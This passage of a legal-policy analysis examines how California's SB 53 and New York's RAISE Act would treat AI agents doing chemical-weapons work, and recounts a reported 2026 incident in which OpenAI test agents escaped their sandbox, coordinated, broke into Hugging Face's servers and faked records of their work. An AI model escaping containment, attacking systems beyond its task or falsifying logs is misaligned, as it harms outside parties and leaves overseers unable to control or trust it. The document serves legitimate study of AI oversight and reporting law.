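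Accomplice liability could also narrow the gap for routine work, because an accomplice's help does not have to be expert-level. A human clerk who orders supplies for a massacre, intending to help it succeed, can be an accomplice to murder. If the agent's instructions reveal the plan and nobody supervises its work, the autonomous-conduct prong may cover clerical help that the assistance prong leaves out. The same help could fall outside the definition if the group checked its agent's orders every day.

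### An agent that the user has deceived

Now suppose the user lies, and the agent believes it is preparing an industrial product for a test in an empty building. It makes the substance and releases it on schedule with no human watching, killing the people inside.

Developers train their models to refuse open requests for weapons, which gives users who want them a reason to lie. As a model gets better at refusing honest requests, a larger share of the remaining danger comes from users who lie. According to Anthropic, the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that it was doing defensive security testing.

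A human who believed the story would not be a murderer, because they would not intend to kill, and someone who thinks a building is empty is not consciously disregarding anyone's life. Under *Williams*, they would not be guilty of assault in California either, because they did not know the fact that made the act dangerous. This is the best argument against coverage, and it follows from assuming that the imagined human has the same information as the agent.

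The best argument for coverage is that the statutes refer to conduct committed by "a human" without specifying which one, so that human could be the user. If the user had personally released the substance, knowing the truth, it would have been murder. Criminal law reaches a similar result when someone uses a child or an animal to commit a crime. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018), drawing on the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy's work, describes the child or animal as an "innocent agent" that lacks the capacity for a guilty mind. The law treats the person who used the child or animal as the one who committed the crime. Reading "a human" to include the user also fits the legislature's stated concern about malicious uses of AI.

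But the autonomous-conduct prong is about what the model did. "A human" most naturally means someone doing the model's job with the model's information. It doesn't naturally mean the user, because the drafters wrote "user" in the evasion prong when they meant the user. A deceived agent's conduct therefore probably falls outside the prong, even when many people die.

The answer changes if the truth was available to the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a rule under which an AI system "knows" any information someone has given it while it is working. If a booking calendar in the agent's files showed 200 people in the building, a court applying that rule could give the imagined human that knowledge. A developer would object that no person could remember every line of 10,000 files, and O'Keefe worries about this kind of strain on the comparison. The objection is weaker if the agent opened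 the calendar that morning to choose a time.

New York's law may cover some deceived agents that California's does not. If the agent had clear warning signs that the building was occupied, a human in its place might have been criminally negligent or reckless. Reckless killing is usually manslaughter, which is not on the list. But the same release injured people, and in New York injuring someone recklessly is assault. Injuring someone through criminal negligence could also be assault, since a toxic substance can be a dangerous instrument. In California, the warning signs would matter only as evidence that the person actually knew people were inside.

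The assistance prong still covers an agent that did skilled work on the weapon, whatever the user told it. Neither prong covers a deceived agent whose work is routine. For example, a group might make a weapon itself and have an unattended agent arrange the delivery, telling it that the package contains cleaning supplies. The agent has given no expert-level help, and a human in its place would have committed no crime.

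Rhode Island's bill would hold developers liable for an AI system's conduct only if the user neither intended that conduct nor caused it through negligence. A user who deceives an agent in order to kill people intends the agent's conduct, so a victim would have to sue the user rather than the developer. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no such exception. This makes sense for laws about risk assessment, because only the developer can test how easily users can deceive its model.

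### A weapon that nobody requested

Suppose a company gives an agent a month-long research project in industrial chemistry and doesn't supervise the work. Nobody mentions weapons, but the agent makes a chemical weapon and releases it, killing more than 50 people.

The prong requires assistance "in the creation or release" of a weapon, and it is hard to say whom the agent assisted in either. The company was not trying to create or release a weapon. It wanted its research done, and the agent may have made the weapon as a step toward finishing that research. Similarly, a lawyer who bribes a juror to help a client win has not assisted the client in bribery if the client knew nothing about it.

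The best argument for coverage is that the assistance prong does not specify who must receive the help. An agent may need people to do some of the physical work. If it sends skilled instructions to technicians at an outside laboratory, and they make the weapon without knowing what it is, they have created a weapon with expert-level assistance. The agent might also divide the work among copies of itself, in which case each copy arguably assists the others.

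The argument about the technicians is fairly strong, because a person can receive help with something without understanding what it is. The argument about copies is weaker, because copies carrying out one plan are more like parts of a single actor than separate actors assisting each other. If the agent makes the weapon entirely with automated equipment, the objection that it assisted nobody is stronger than any reply. Whether the assistance prong applies could then depend on whether the laboratory employs technicians. That is an odd way to distinguish between dangerous agents, and it suggests that the drafters did not have this case in mind.

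The autonomous-conduct prong fits much better because nobody requested or supervised the weapons work, and a person who knowingly released a chemical weapon among people would have shown at least conscious disregard for their lives. The developer's best reply is that nothing proves malice. The user never told the agent to hurt anyone, so the evidence has to come from the agent's behavior, and the release might have been an error in a badly planned experiment.

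That reply could succeed if the agent had made a toxic by-product that leaked, but it is much less persuasive if the agent chose a crowded place or tried again after a first attempt failed. O'Keefe and colleagues describe an intention as largely a plan or disposition to pursue an end and avoid what would frustrate it. An agent's records can show such a plan even if no person gave the agent that plan.

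There may be no one to convict in this case. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that when an AI system makes independent decisions, a person can be too far removed from its conduct for anyone to prove that person had the required state of mind. The company's managers did not intend or expect a weapon, so a murder charge against them would probably fail. The autonomous-conduct prong avoids this difficulty because it covers conduct that would be a crime such as murder if a human had committed it. The developer could therefore have a catastrophic risk to report even though no one is guilty of murder.

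### Contamination that injures no one

Finally, suppose the weapon that nobody requested contaminates an empty business district at night. No one is hurt, but the buildings are unusable and the loss exceeds $1 billion, which meets the harm threshold.

Nobody died, so there was no murder. The best argument for coverage is that the agent committed theft, because the owners have lost the use of their property. New York's definition of larceny slightly supports this argument, since it includes someone who "withholds" property as well as someone who takes it. But the agent damaged the buildings rather than keeping them for itself or anyone else, and both states treat property damage as a separate crime. A court that called contamination theft would have to call almost any serious vandalism theft too. Extortion would apply only if the agent had used the threat of contamination to obtain something.

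If the district was occupied but everyone escaped unhurt, the release could still be assault in California if the agent had information showing that people were there and that the release would probably injure them. The man in *Williams* also hit nobody. In New York, the same release would be attempted assault at most, and attempts are not on the list. The event could therefore count under California's definition of catastrophic risk but not under New York's, although the two definitions use the same words.

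If the district really was empty, the agent's conduct matches no listed crime in either state. The assistance prong would cover the contamination if someone had asked for the weapon and the agent's help was expert-level. If nobody asked, that prong may not apply, because there was no one to assist, which would leave only the evasion prong.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI agents could comply with existing human laws and still do serious harm, because legislators did not write those laws for systems that operate at such speed and scale. The empty district is a simpler problem. Contaminating it would already be a crime, but not one of the four the legislators chose.

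California already punishes some uses of such weapons that hurt no one. Section 11418 sets prison terms of up to 12 years for using one against the food supply, drinking water, livestock or crops, and up to 6 years for widespread damage to public natural resources. Adding the whole section to SB 53's list would close most of the gap, because making the weapon would then qualify, whatever the target. The same amendment would not work in New York, because Article 490 covers possession only with intent to harm people, and its offenses for using a weapon require at least a grave risk to someone's life or safety. New York would also have to add serious damage to property.

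## The 2026 Hugging Face breach: loss of control and what must be reported

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were not working on weapons, but nobody had told them to attack another company, so their conduct is a good real example of the evasion prong. That prong may be the only one that fits some cases in which an agent makes a weapon nobody requested. The breach also showed how little a developer must report to the state when nobody has been hurt.

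### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some found ways to reach the internet and one another, then looked outside the company for help in passing the test. On July 11 they began running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and over the following days they obtained a limited amount of private data. An internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release was responsible for most of the attack.

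Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. On July 19, OpenAI's security staff received an alert about unusual activity. They linked it to the breach on July 20 and disclosed the company's role on July 21.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Those agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, so these figures leave out earlier episodes during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network.

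### How the three prongs apply

The assistance prong does not apply because the agents were not helping anyone with a weapon. The other two prongs describe the agents' conduct well.

Breaking into another company's servers is a cyberattack in the ordinary sense of the word. OpenAI's staff did not connect the agents to the attack until nine days after it began, and OpenAI wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". The company had told the agents to hack, but only the targets in the test, and an instruction given beforehand is not oversight of what follows. One agent paused because the attack seemed unauthorized, then continued after another agent posted its approval. That approval was not oversight either, because only human oversight counts under the autonomous-conduct prong.

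The agents also got past OpenAI's limits on where they could go and whom they could contact, which is the most natural meaning of "evading the control" of a developer. OpenAI could reply that it kept the power to stop the agents and eventually used it, but the statute's word "evading" does not suggest that the escape has to be permanent.

The breach did not meet the harm threshold. Nobody reported a death or an injury, and nothing suggests losses near $1 billion. The breach still bears on catastrophic risk, because such a risk can exist before any harm occurs. A developer whose agents have broken into one company can foresee that similar agents might break into a hospital network. OpenAI's framework has to address that danger, and so do any assessments of internal use that the company summarizes for California's Office of Emergency Services.

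### Whether an obedient agent can evade control

OpenAI both developed and used these agents, so it made no difference whose control they evaded, but the distinction will often matter when an agent is used for weapons work. For example, a user might get an agent to design a chemical weapon even though the developer forbids such work and has trained the model to refuse it. The agent is then under the user's control but is breaking the developer's rules. The evasion prong covers a model that evades the control of its "frontier developer or user", and neither state defines "evading" or "control".

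The argument for coverage starts from the word "or", which suggests that escaping the control of either the developer or the user is enough. A developer cannot watch every conversation, so its rules and training are much of the control it has. A model that breaks those rules has, in practice, escaped that control.

But "evading" describes something a model does to get around a limit. If a user lies to the agent or pressures it into helping, it is the user who has gotten around the developer's safeguard. The broad reading would also make much of the definition pointless. Developers commonly forbid both weapons work and cyberattacks, so nearly every misuse would count as evasion, and it would no longer matter whether help with a weapon was expert-level or whether a human was supervising a cyberattack. The California Legislature's findings in SB 53 also support the narrower reading. They refer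 to risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", and an agent that obeys a murderer is a case of malicious use.

If a user tells an agent to conceal its work from the developer's monitoring and the agent does so, it has evaded the developer's control. Nothing in the text excuses evasion that a user requested. A developer might prefer a much narrower reading, under which a model cannot be evading control as long as either the developer or the user still controls it, but that reading goes too far because it would excuse this concealment.

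On the best reading, escaping either party's control is enough, but the model must do so through its own actions. The table applies this reading to weapons agents.

| What the agent does | Does it evade control? |
|---|---|
| Obeys a user who has lied about the project | Probably not |
| Obeys a user openly, against the developer's rules | Probably not |
| Hides its work from the developer on the user's orders | Yes, the developer's |
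| Keeps working after the user tells it to stop | Yes, the user's |
| Starts weapons work nobody requested, and gets past a restriction to do it | Yes |
| Starts weapons work nobody requested, using only the access it already has | Arguable |

For a directed agent that does skilled work, the evasion prong seldom changes the outcome, because the assistance prong already applies. It matters more for an agent that only places orders and answers mail. If that agent disguises its orders to hide them from the developer, it falls under the evasion prong, even though none of its work is expert-level. The same is true of an agent that carries out a cyberattack under close human supervision.

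The hardest case is the last row of the table, in which the research agent makes a chemical weapon with equipment it is allowed to use. The developer could argue that the agent evaded no control because it crossed no limit that anyone had set. The counterargument is that giving an agent a task is itself a form of control, which the agent evades if it pursues something else.

The Hugging Face breach does not settle this, because those agents both departed from their task and broke through restrictions. But it does suggest that an agent's written reasoning could be useful evidence. METR found agents that joined the attack while acknowledging in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned work. If a weapons agent's records contained a similar acknowledgment, its conduct would look like evasion rather than a misunderstanding. The evasion prong could then cover the agent that contaminates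 an empty business district, whose conduct may not fall under any other prong.

### Four kinds of reportable incident

A frontier developer must report an event to the state only if it is a "critical safety incident". The statutes list four kinds.

| Kind of incident | Harm required | Did the breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, or modification or removal of, a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) | Death or bodily injury | No |
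| Harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Harm above the threshold, on the best reading | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Disputable |

On August 10, the Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, testified that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Snow was plainly right about the types of incident that are reportable only if they cause harm. A single injury would have made the loss of control reportable, but no one was injured.

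The item on catastrophic risk covers only harm above the threshold, because a catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of harm on that scale and has not materialized until such harm happens. Someone could argue that the item also covers smaller harms, since it refers to "harm" without giving an amount, but that reading doesn't fit the definition.

SB 53's only exclusion for evaluations is in its item on deception, and it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

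METR also found some deception. Agents had researched ways to fake, edit or delete the records of their own work, and roughly 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some faked output, all on a small scale. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read these records and fail them for cheating. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, added that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

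OpenAI could therefore argue that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and that a scoring program is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. The state could answer that the scorer belonged to OpenAI, and that a developer would read the same records to find out what its agents had done. The joint attack by 700 agents on an outside company is fairly strong evidence of increased risk. The question is close enough that Snow's answer should not settle it, especially since METR published its findings 16 days after the hearing.

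Other states have reason to watch how California resolves such questions. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere (Ziosi 2026). New York's RAISE Act uses the same four kinds of incident as SB 53.

### A weapons agent caught before anyone is hurt

Suppose a developer discovers that an agent has spent three weeks designing a chemical weapon for a user. The developer closes the account, and nobody has been hurt. The agent gave expert-level assistance, so the case falls under the assistance prong, and the developer's framework has to address such cases. But the developer need not report the event as a critical safety incident, because it caused no harm and the agent did not deceive the developer.

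The result is much the same for an agent that began the weapons work on its own. Its conduct may fall under the evasion prong, but a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Unless the agent also used deception, the developer could shut it down without telling the state.

Something close to the first case seems to have happened already. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Anthropic said it had found and blocked people's efforts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. If nobody was hurt and the models deceived no one at Anthropic, neither state's reporting rule would cover those efforts.

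The 24-hour rule for emergencies applies only when a developer discovers that "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the event must first be one of the four kinds of incident. The rule would therefore not apply to a user who has lost the account but kept the finished design, and perhaps the materials, even though that user may be an imminent danger to many people.

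In a September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described incident reporting as a way to ensure that the state tracks "severe or high-risk events" and addresses them in time. A nearly finished chemical weapon would ordinarily count as a high-risk event. But the committee also noted that recent amendments had limited some kinds of incident to "those that actually result in harm", which excludes such a weapon.

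There are reasons to require reports only after harm occurs. Developers may block many suspicious requests, most of them probably from curious or confused people, and a duty to report them all could make the few that matter harder to find. A company that finds a real plot can call the police without being required to, and California's whistleblower protections apply before anyone is hurt.

These reasons are weaker for weapons than for most other dangers. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested rules for deciding which AI incidents to escalate to international authorities. They point out that a developer may see a model help with a CBRN weapon but never see the harm, which happens outside its systems. A rule that requires a report only after harm occurs could therefore produce no report, because the developer might not learn that an attack months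 later involved its model.

Gomez and colleagues argue for escalation before harm when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the dangerous conduct and its result. They cite the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox, however few people are sick. Of SB 53's four kinds of incident, they found that only the one on deception works without confirmed harm. (The version of the model-weights item they quote also includes property damage, but the definition that governs reports to the state requires death or bodily injury.)

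Their own framework immediately escalates help with a CBRN weapon, theft of model weights and loss of developer control, even if no one has been hurt. When they tested it on ten incidents, it excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, so they must not have classified the plot as CBRN assistance. A duty to report before harm would therefore miss some cases. Someone would still have to establish that a model had helped, and the developer is usually in the best position to do that.

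### Fifteen days or 72 hours

A developer must report to California within 15 days of discovering a reportable incident, and to New York within 72 hours of determining or reasonably believing that one has occurred. If the Hugging Face breach had been reportable in both states and OpenAI had discovered it on July 20, its reports would have been due on August 4 in California and July 23 in New York. OpenAI made a public statement on July 21, before both deadlines, but a public statement is not a report to the state.

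The reporting period may also start sooner in New York. OpenAI wrote that one of its teams had noticed some of the agents' unauthorized communication and internet access in late May, but that the leaders who responded to a security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. A weapons agent could leave clues scattered across a company in the same way. In California, the company could say it discovered nothing until someone put the clues together. New York could argue that the company already had enough facts for a reasonable belief, even if no employee had drawn the conclusion. Twelve days matter a great deal if an attack has injured people and the attackers still have more of the weapon.

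New York's law would not have changed the result for the Hugging Face breach. Enforcement begins only in January 2027, and the New York State Legislature adopted California's four kinds of incident word for word, so the law's shorter reporting deadline does not apply to an event outside those four kinds. The act also covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York. It might not cover an internal research model that a company builds and runs in another state, though New York could argue that an agent operates wherever the computers it breaks into are located.

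The repealed version of the RAISE Act would have been more useful, because it required developers to report some autonomous behavior before it caused any harm. New York's new office could restore part of that requirement through its power to consider additional reporting requirements. For example, it could ask large developers to report any agent they catch giving expert-level help with a weapon.

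### The response in California

Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. He is probably right, because SB 1047 would have required reports of some unrequested autonomous behavior before anyone was hurt. But the behavior also had to show an increased risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed whether a break-in at a software company did. In July, Wiener had defended SB 53 to KQED as a strong law but said the work was not finished.

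The Office of Emergency Services replied that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but few such incidents involve hundreds of agents acting without human direction. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom said that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the yearly recommendations under the law do not cover the list of reportable incidents, so changing the list would take a new bill. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, raised a more basic problem at the hearing, saying it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

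Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the breach and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued the company (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). He accused OpenAI of making agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary" to protect users (quoted in Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). SB 53 sets no minimum standard for safeguards, so such an accusation could succeed under it only if OpenAI had departed from its own framework or misdescribed its safeguards. Other laws might support the accusation. The lawsuit therefore may not produce a ruling on what "evading" means or which incidents a developer must report.

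In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to improve security and to monitor new models for serious incidents, such as break-ins, during training and evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost of these requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the protections might be necessary.

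The governor's deadline for signing that year's bills passed on September 30 (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). In late October, after questioning AI executives at a hearing, lawmakers were still calling for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 2026). Spangler reported that Newsom's recent proposals include a "kill switch" for shutting models down.

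Neither OpenAI's request nor a kill switch would do much to ensure that the state hears about a weapons agent that a developer catches in time. OpenAI's request concerns models still in development, but a person who wants a weapon will usually use a model already on the market. A kill switch would help the developer stop the agent, but the developer would still have no duty to tell the state that someone had nearly finished a weapon.

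## How developers classify and test weapons work by agents

SB 53 and the RAISE Act let each large developer set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and then hold the developer to the framework it publishes. The company's own categories therefore largely determine whether anyone tests an agent's ability to do weapons work before an attack. A company that checks only whether its models can teach people about weapons may never test how much of a weapons project a model can carry out by itself.

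Brookings estimated that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three treat weapons and loss of control as separate categories, but they define dangerous weapons work differently.

### Voluntary policies and documents written for the law

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy first adopted in 2023. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. It uses "catastrophic risk" for extreme outcomes such as existential threats, and a footnote leaves SB 53's definition to separate compliance documents. A chemical attack that kills 60 people exceeds the statutory harm threshold but is far from an existential threat, so the policy alone would be a poor guide to what the law covers.

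Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. Anthropic said the framework covers cyber offense, CBRN threats, AI sabotage and loss of control, with tiers for evaluating models in these categories. California law requires the company to follow this framework. Departing from its voluntary policy would probably not in itself be a violation, although a materially false statement about catastrophic risk in that policy could be.

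OpenAI has a similar pair of frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* is its own policy, with capability levels called High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026, is OpenAI's framework for SB 53 and its public summary for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI.

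In the newer document, OpenAI restates California's harm threshold as more than 50 "fatalities" or $1 billion in property damage. This wording omits serious injuries, which a chemical weapon could cause in large numbers while killing few people. OpenAI gives the threshold only as an example of severe harm, so an attack that mainly injures people isn't necessarily excluded, but employees who relied on the example could overlook that kind of attack.

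The third company's main document is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Version 3.1 appeared on April 17, 2026.

### Help for a person or work by the model

Anthropic's voluntary policy has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. The company calls these CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon with potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could guide the development of a novel weapon with potential consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

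CB-1 is clearly about help to a person. CB-2 comes closer to measuring the model's own performance because it compares the model with a human specialist, but it still assumes that a team is using the model. An agent directed by an untrained user could show that a model meets CB-1, whether the agent gave advice or did the work. CB-1 includes obtaining a weapon and does not require expert-level help, so an agent that only placed orders could count if its help was significant, even though it probably falls outside the assistance prong.

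OpenAI's SB 53 framework uses three tiers for CBRN risks:

- Tier 1 covers models that add little to public sources, or that give experts minor help.
- Tier 2 covers models that give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI defines novices as people with a basic relevant technical background.
- Tier 3 covers models that can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. It also covers models that, once connected to tools and equipment, can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat "without human intervention".

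Tier 3 therefore covers both help to a person and the model's own performance. OpenAI's examples include a model that autonomously handles everything from design to deployment, which closely matches an agent that needs only one instruction. But the wording on human intervention applies only to biological threats. A model that could make a known chemical weapon by itself would presumably reach Tier 2, since it could also help novices, but OpenAI's definition would not clearly put it in Tier 3.

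The examples for Tier 2 describe "information" similar to what a person would get from talking to subject-matter experts, which suggests what OpenAI might regard as expert-level assistance. This is close to the advice-only reading of the statute, but the tier's definition uses the broader word "assistance" and does not exclude acts. A company that tested only for the examples would learn little about what its agents can do.

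Google DeepMind defines its CBRN thresholds entirely in terms of "uplift", an increase in what people can do. A model reaches the critical level when it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. In April, the company added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm. An agent's physical or clerical work could count as uplift, because the thresholds depend on the added harm, whatever form the help takes. The company's broader description of the CBRN category, which refers to assisting in the "execution" of a threat, also fits an agent that helps release a weapon.

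The table compares the voluntary Anthropic policy with the other two frameworks.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons threshold | Help to people with basic training; substitution for scarce specialists | Help to novices or experts; completion of a biological project without human intervention | Uplift to people with low to medium resources |
| Is autonomy or loss of control separate? | Yes, under misaligned AI and automated research | Yes, under loss of control | Yes, under machine learning research and misalignment |
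| Weapons work nobody requested | No specific threshold | The biological part of Tier 3 fits the capability; no specific threshold for starting such work unasked | No specific threshold |

The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI's Tier 2 uses the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's CB-2 uses the best AI models of 2023. Under SB 53, information from another foundation model does not count as publicly available. Google DeepMind's baseline follows the same principle, while Anthropic's includes the abilities of 2023 models.

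Google DeepMind departs from that principle when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It may consider whether another company has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since its own release may then add less risk. But the other company's release would not bring the output of Google DeepMind's model within the public-information exclusion. The risk could still be catastrophic under the statute, and Google DeepMind would still have to address it.

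For public information, the criterion in OpenAI's Tier 2 examples is whether a non-specialist would find it difficult to obtain from the internet or manuals. This is close to SB 1047's "ordinary person" test, which California dropped. A plan that an agent assembled from hundreds of technical papers could easily meet OpenAI's criterion, so OpenAI's categories are clearer about that case than the law is.

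### Weapons work that nobody requested

An agent that starts work on a chemical weapon on its own is difficult to place in any of the three frameworks. Google DeepMind defines misuse as "threat actors" using a model's capabilities to cause harm. If a company gave its agent an ordinary research project and the agent turned to weapons work, no threat actor would be involved. The case would fall under misalignment, where Google DeepMind's tracked level concerns a model's stealth and its understanding of its situation. That level can show that a model might escape human control, but it does not measure what kind of weapon the model could then make.

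Anthropic's category for misaligned AI covers systems that have access to sensitive assets and could carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The company expects such cases mainly inside AI developers at first, and perhaps later in governments. An agent that contaminates a business district while working for a chemical company would not obviously qualify.

Another category in the same policy comes closer. It covers AI systems that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of leading researchers, in fields that could include weapons development. But Anthropic's evaluations for this category currently cover only AI research. The company explains that AI research suits the strengths of current AI systems and is easier to assess than other fields, and that progress in it could make all the other threats develop faster. These are sensible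 reasons to begin with AI research, but the category still has no separate test for the automation of weapons research.

OpenAI's loss-of-control category combines the evasion prong with most of the autonomous-conduct prong. Its tiers measure how well a model performs complex tasks and avoids detection. An agent could do weapons work without hiding anything from its developer, and so show none of the stealth that the upper tiers describe. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

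OpenAI's framework treats cyberattacks as a separate category that includes help to human attackers, so it covers attacks carried out under human supervision. SB 53's autonomous-conduct prong probably leaves those out. OpenAI must keep its promises in the framework about such attacks, but those promises do not require it to report one to the state.

Coverage is weaker for models that a company uses internally. OpenAI's SB 53 framework covers externally deployed models "and in some cases" internal ones, for risks from circumventing oversight. SB 53 itself covers catastrophic risk from internal use generally and gives circumvention as one example. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse for external releases but not for internal use, although it assesses misalignment risks from high-risk internal use once a model reaches the relevant level. Internal use is a present concern because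 the Hugging Face breach involved agents in an internal test.

Some safeguards against misuse would still help with weapons work that no user requested. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that scan for dangerous content, to enforce its limits on weapons. A classifier could flag a chemical weapon design whether or not a user had requested it. It would be much less likely to flag an ordinary purchase order, and it would be of little use if the company had exempted the account for legitimate scientific work.

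### What the system cards measured

Anthropic tested its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 with questions, trials involving human participants, and tasks the model did itself. The model's system card lists expert red teaming (specialists probing a model for dangerous abilities), two trials of how well the model helps people, and several automated evaluations. The card covers autonomy evaluations in a separate section.

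In one trial, participants worked on virology protocols, which are written plans for laboratory work. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the card's results, reports that those who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used an earlier model, Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for an agentic version of Mythos Preview. But a plan with four critical failures would probably not work as written, so the trial is better evidence of substantial help than of a finished capability.

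Another evaluation compared Mythos Preview with leading U.S. specialists in machine learning for biology. The task was to model the relationship between biological sequences and their functions, which requires computational skill rather than factual recall. On average, the model performed above the specialists' 75th percentile, but it did not consistently reach the 90th. A human team would have good reason to delegate such work to the model.

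The question-answering results were less informative about progress. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions, the models scored between 0.40 and 0.57, and Mythos Preview did about as well as earlier models or slightly better. Scores on longer written virology tasks were between 0.79 and 1.00, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. The drop in critical failures from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview suggests that models can become more useful in practice while their question-answering scores hardly change.

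When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 in June, it treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, after testing Mythos 5.1 under both its voluntary policy and its SB 53 framework, Anthropic reached the same conclusions about the two thresholds, again with some uncertainty about CB-2.

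After a CB-1 finding, a company cannot easily deny that its model could pose a risk under the assistance prong. If a model can meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, some of that help is likely to be expert-level. The company can still argue that its safeguards reduce the risk, but the law requires it to describe those safeguards in its framework.

OpenAI applied a similar standard to ChatGPT agent, its first general-purpose agent, when it launched the product in 2025. It treated the agent as High for biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The threshold still concerned help to a novice, although the agent could take actions on a user's behalf. In August 2026, OpenAI treated its updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna models as High for cybersecurity as well as for biology and chemistry.

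Independent testers have begun to assess knowledge and multi-step work separately. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, describes four benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory reasoning, with scores from PhD-level experts for comparison. SecureBio also used agentic benchmarks to measure the model's ability to design and carry out complex work. Using both types can distinguish a model that can only answer questions from one that can apply its knowledge over many steps, a distinction closer to the one between advising and acting. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full abilities, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

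System cards also report whether models are willing to do harmful work. In its overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the model handled harmful requests in agentic settings, including requests for help planning violent attacks, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. Such results are useful evidence about directed agents, because a capable model that reliably refuses is much less dangerous, but they cannot show what an agent will do without a harmful request.

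By July 2026, Google DeepMind had not found a model that reached its critical level for weapons. In Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Helen King, the company's vice president of responsibility, cited evaluations that Google DeepMind runs throughout development and said it would not launch a model that was reaching a critical level without appropriate safeguards. Her statement concerns Google's own threshold, so it does not rule out that a Google model could provide expert-level assistance under SB 53.

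### Whether acting already matters more than advising

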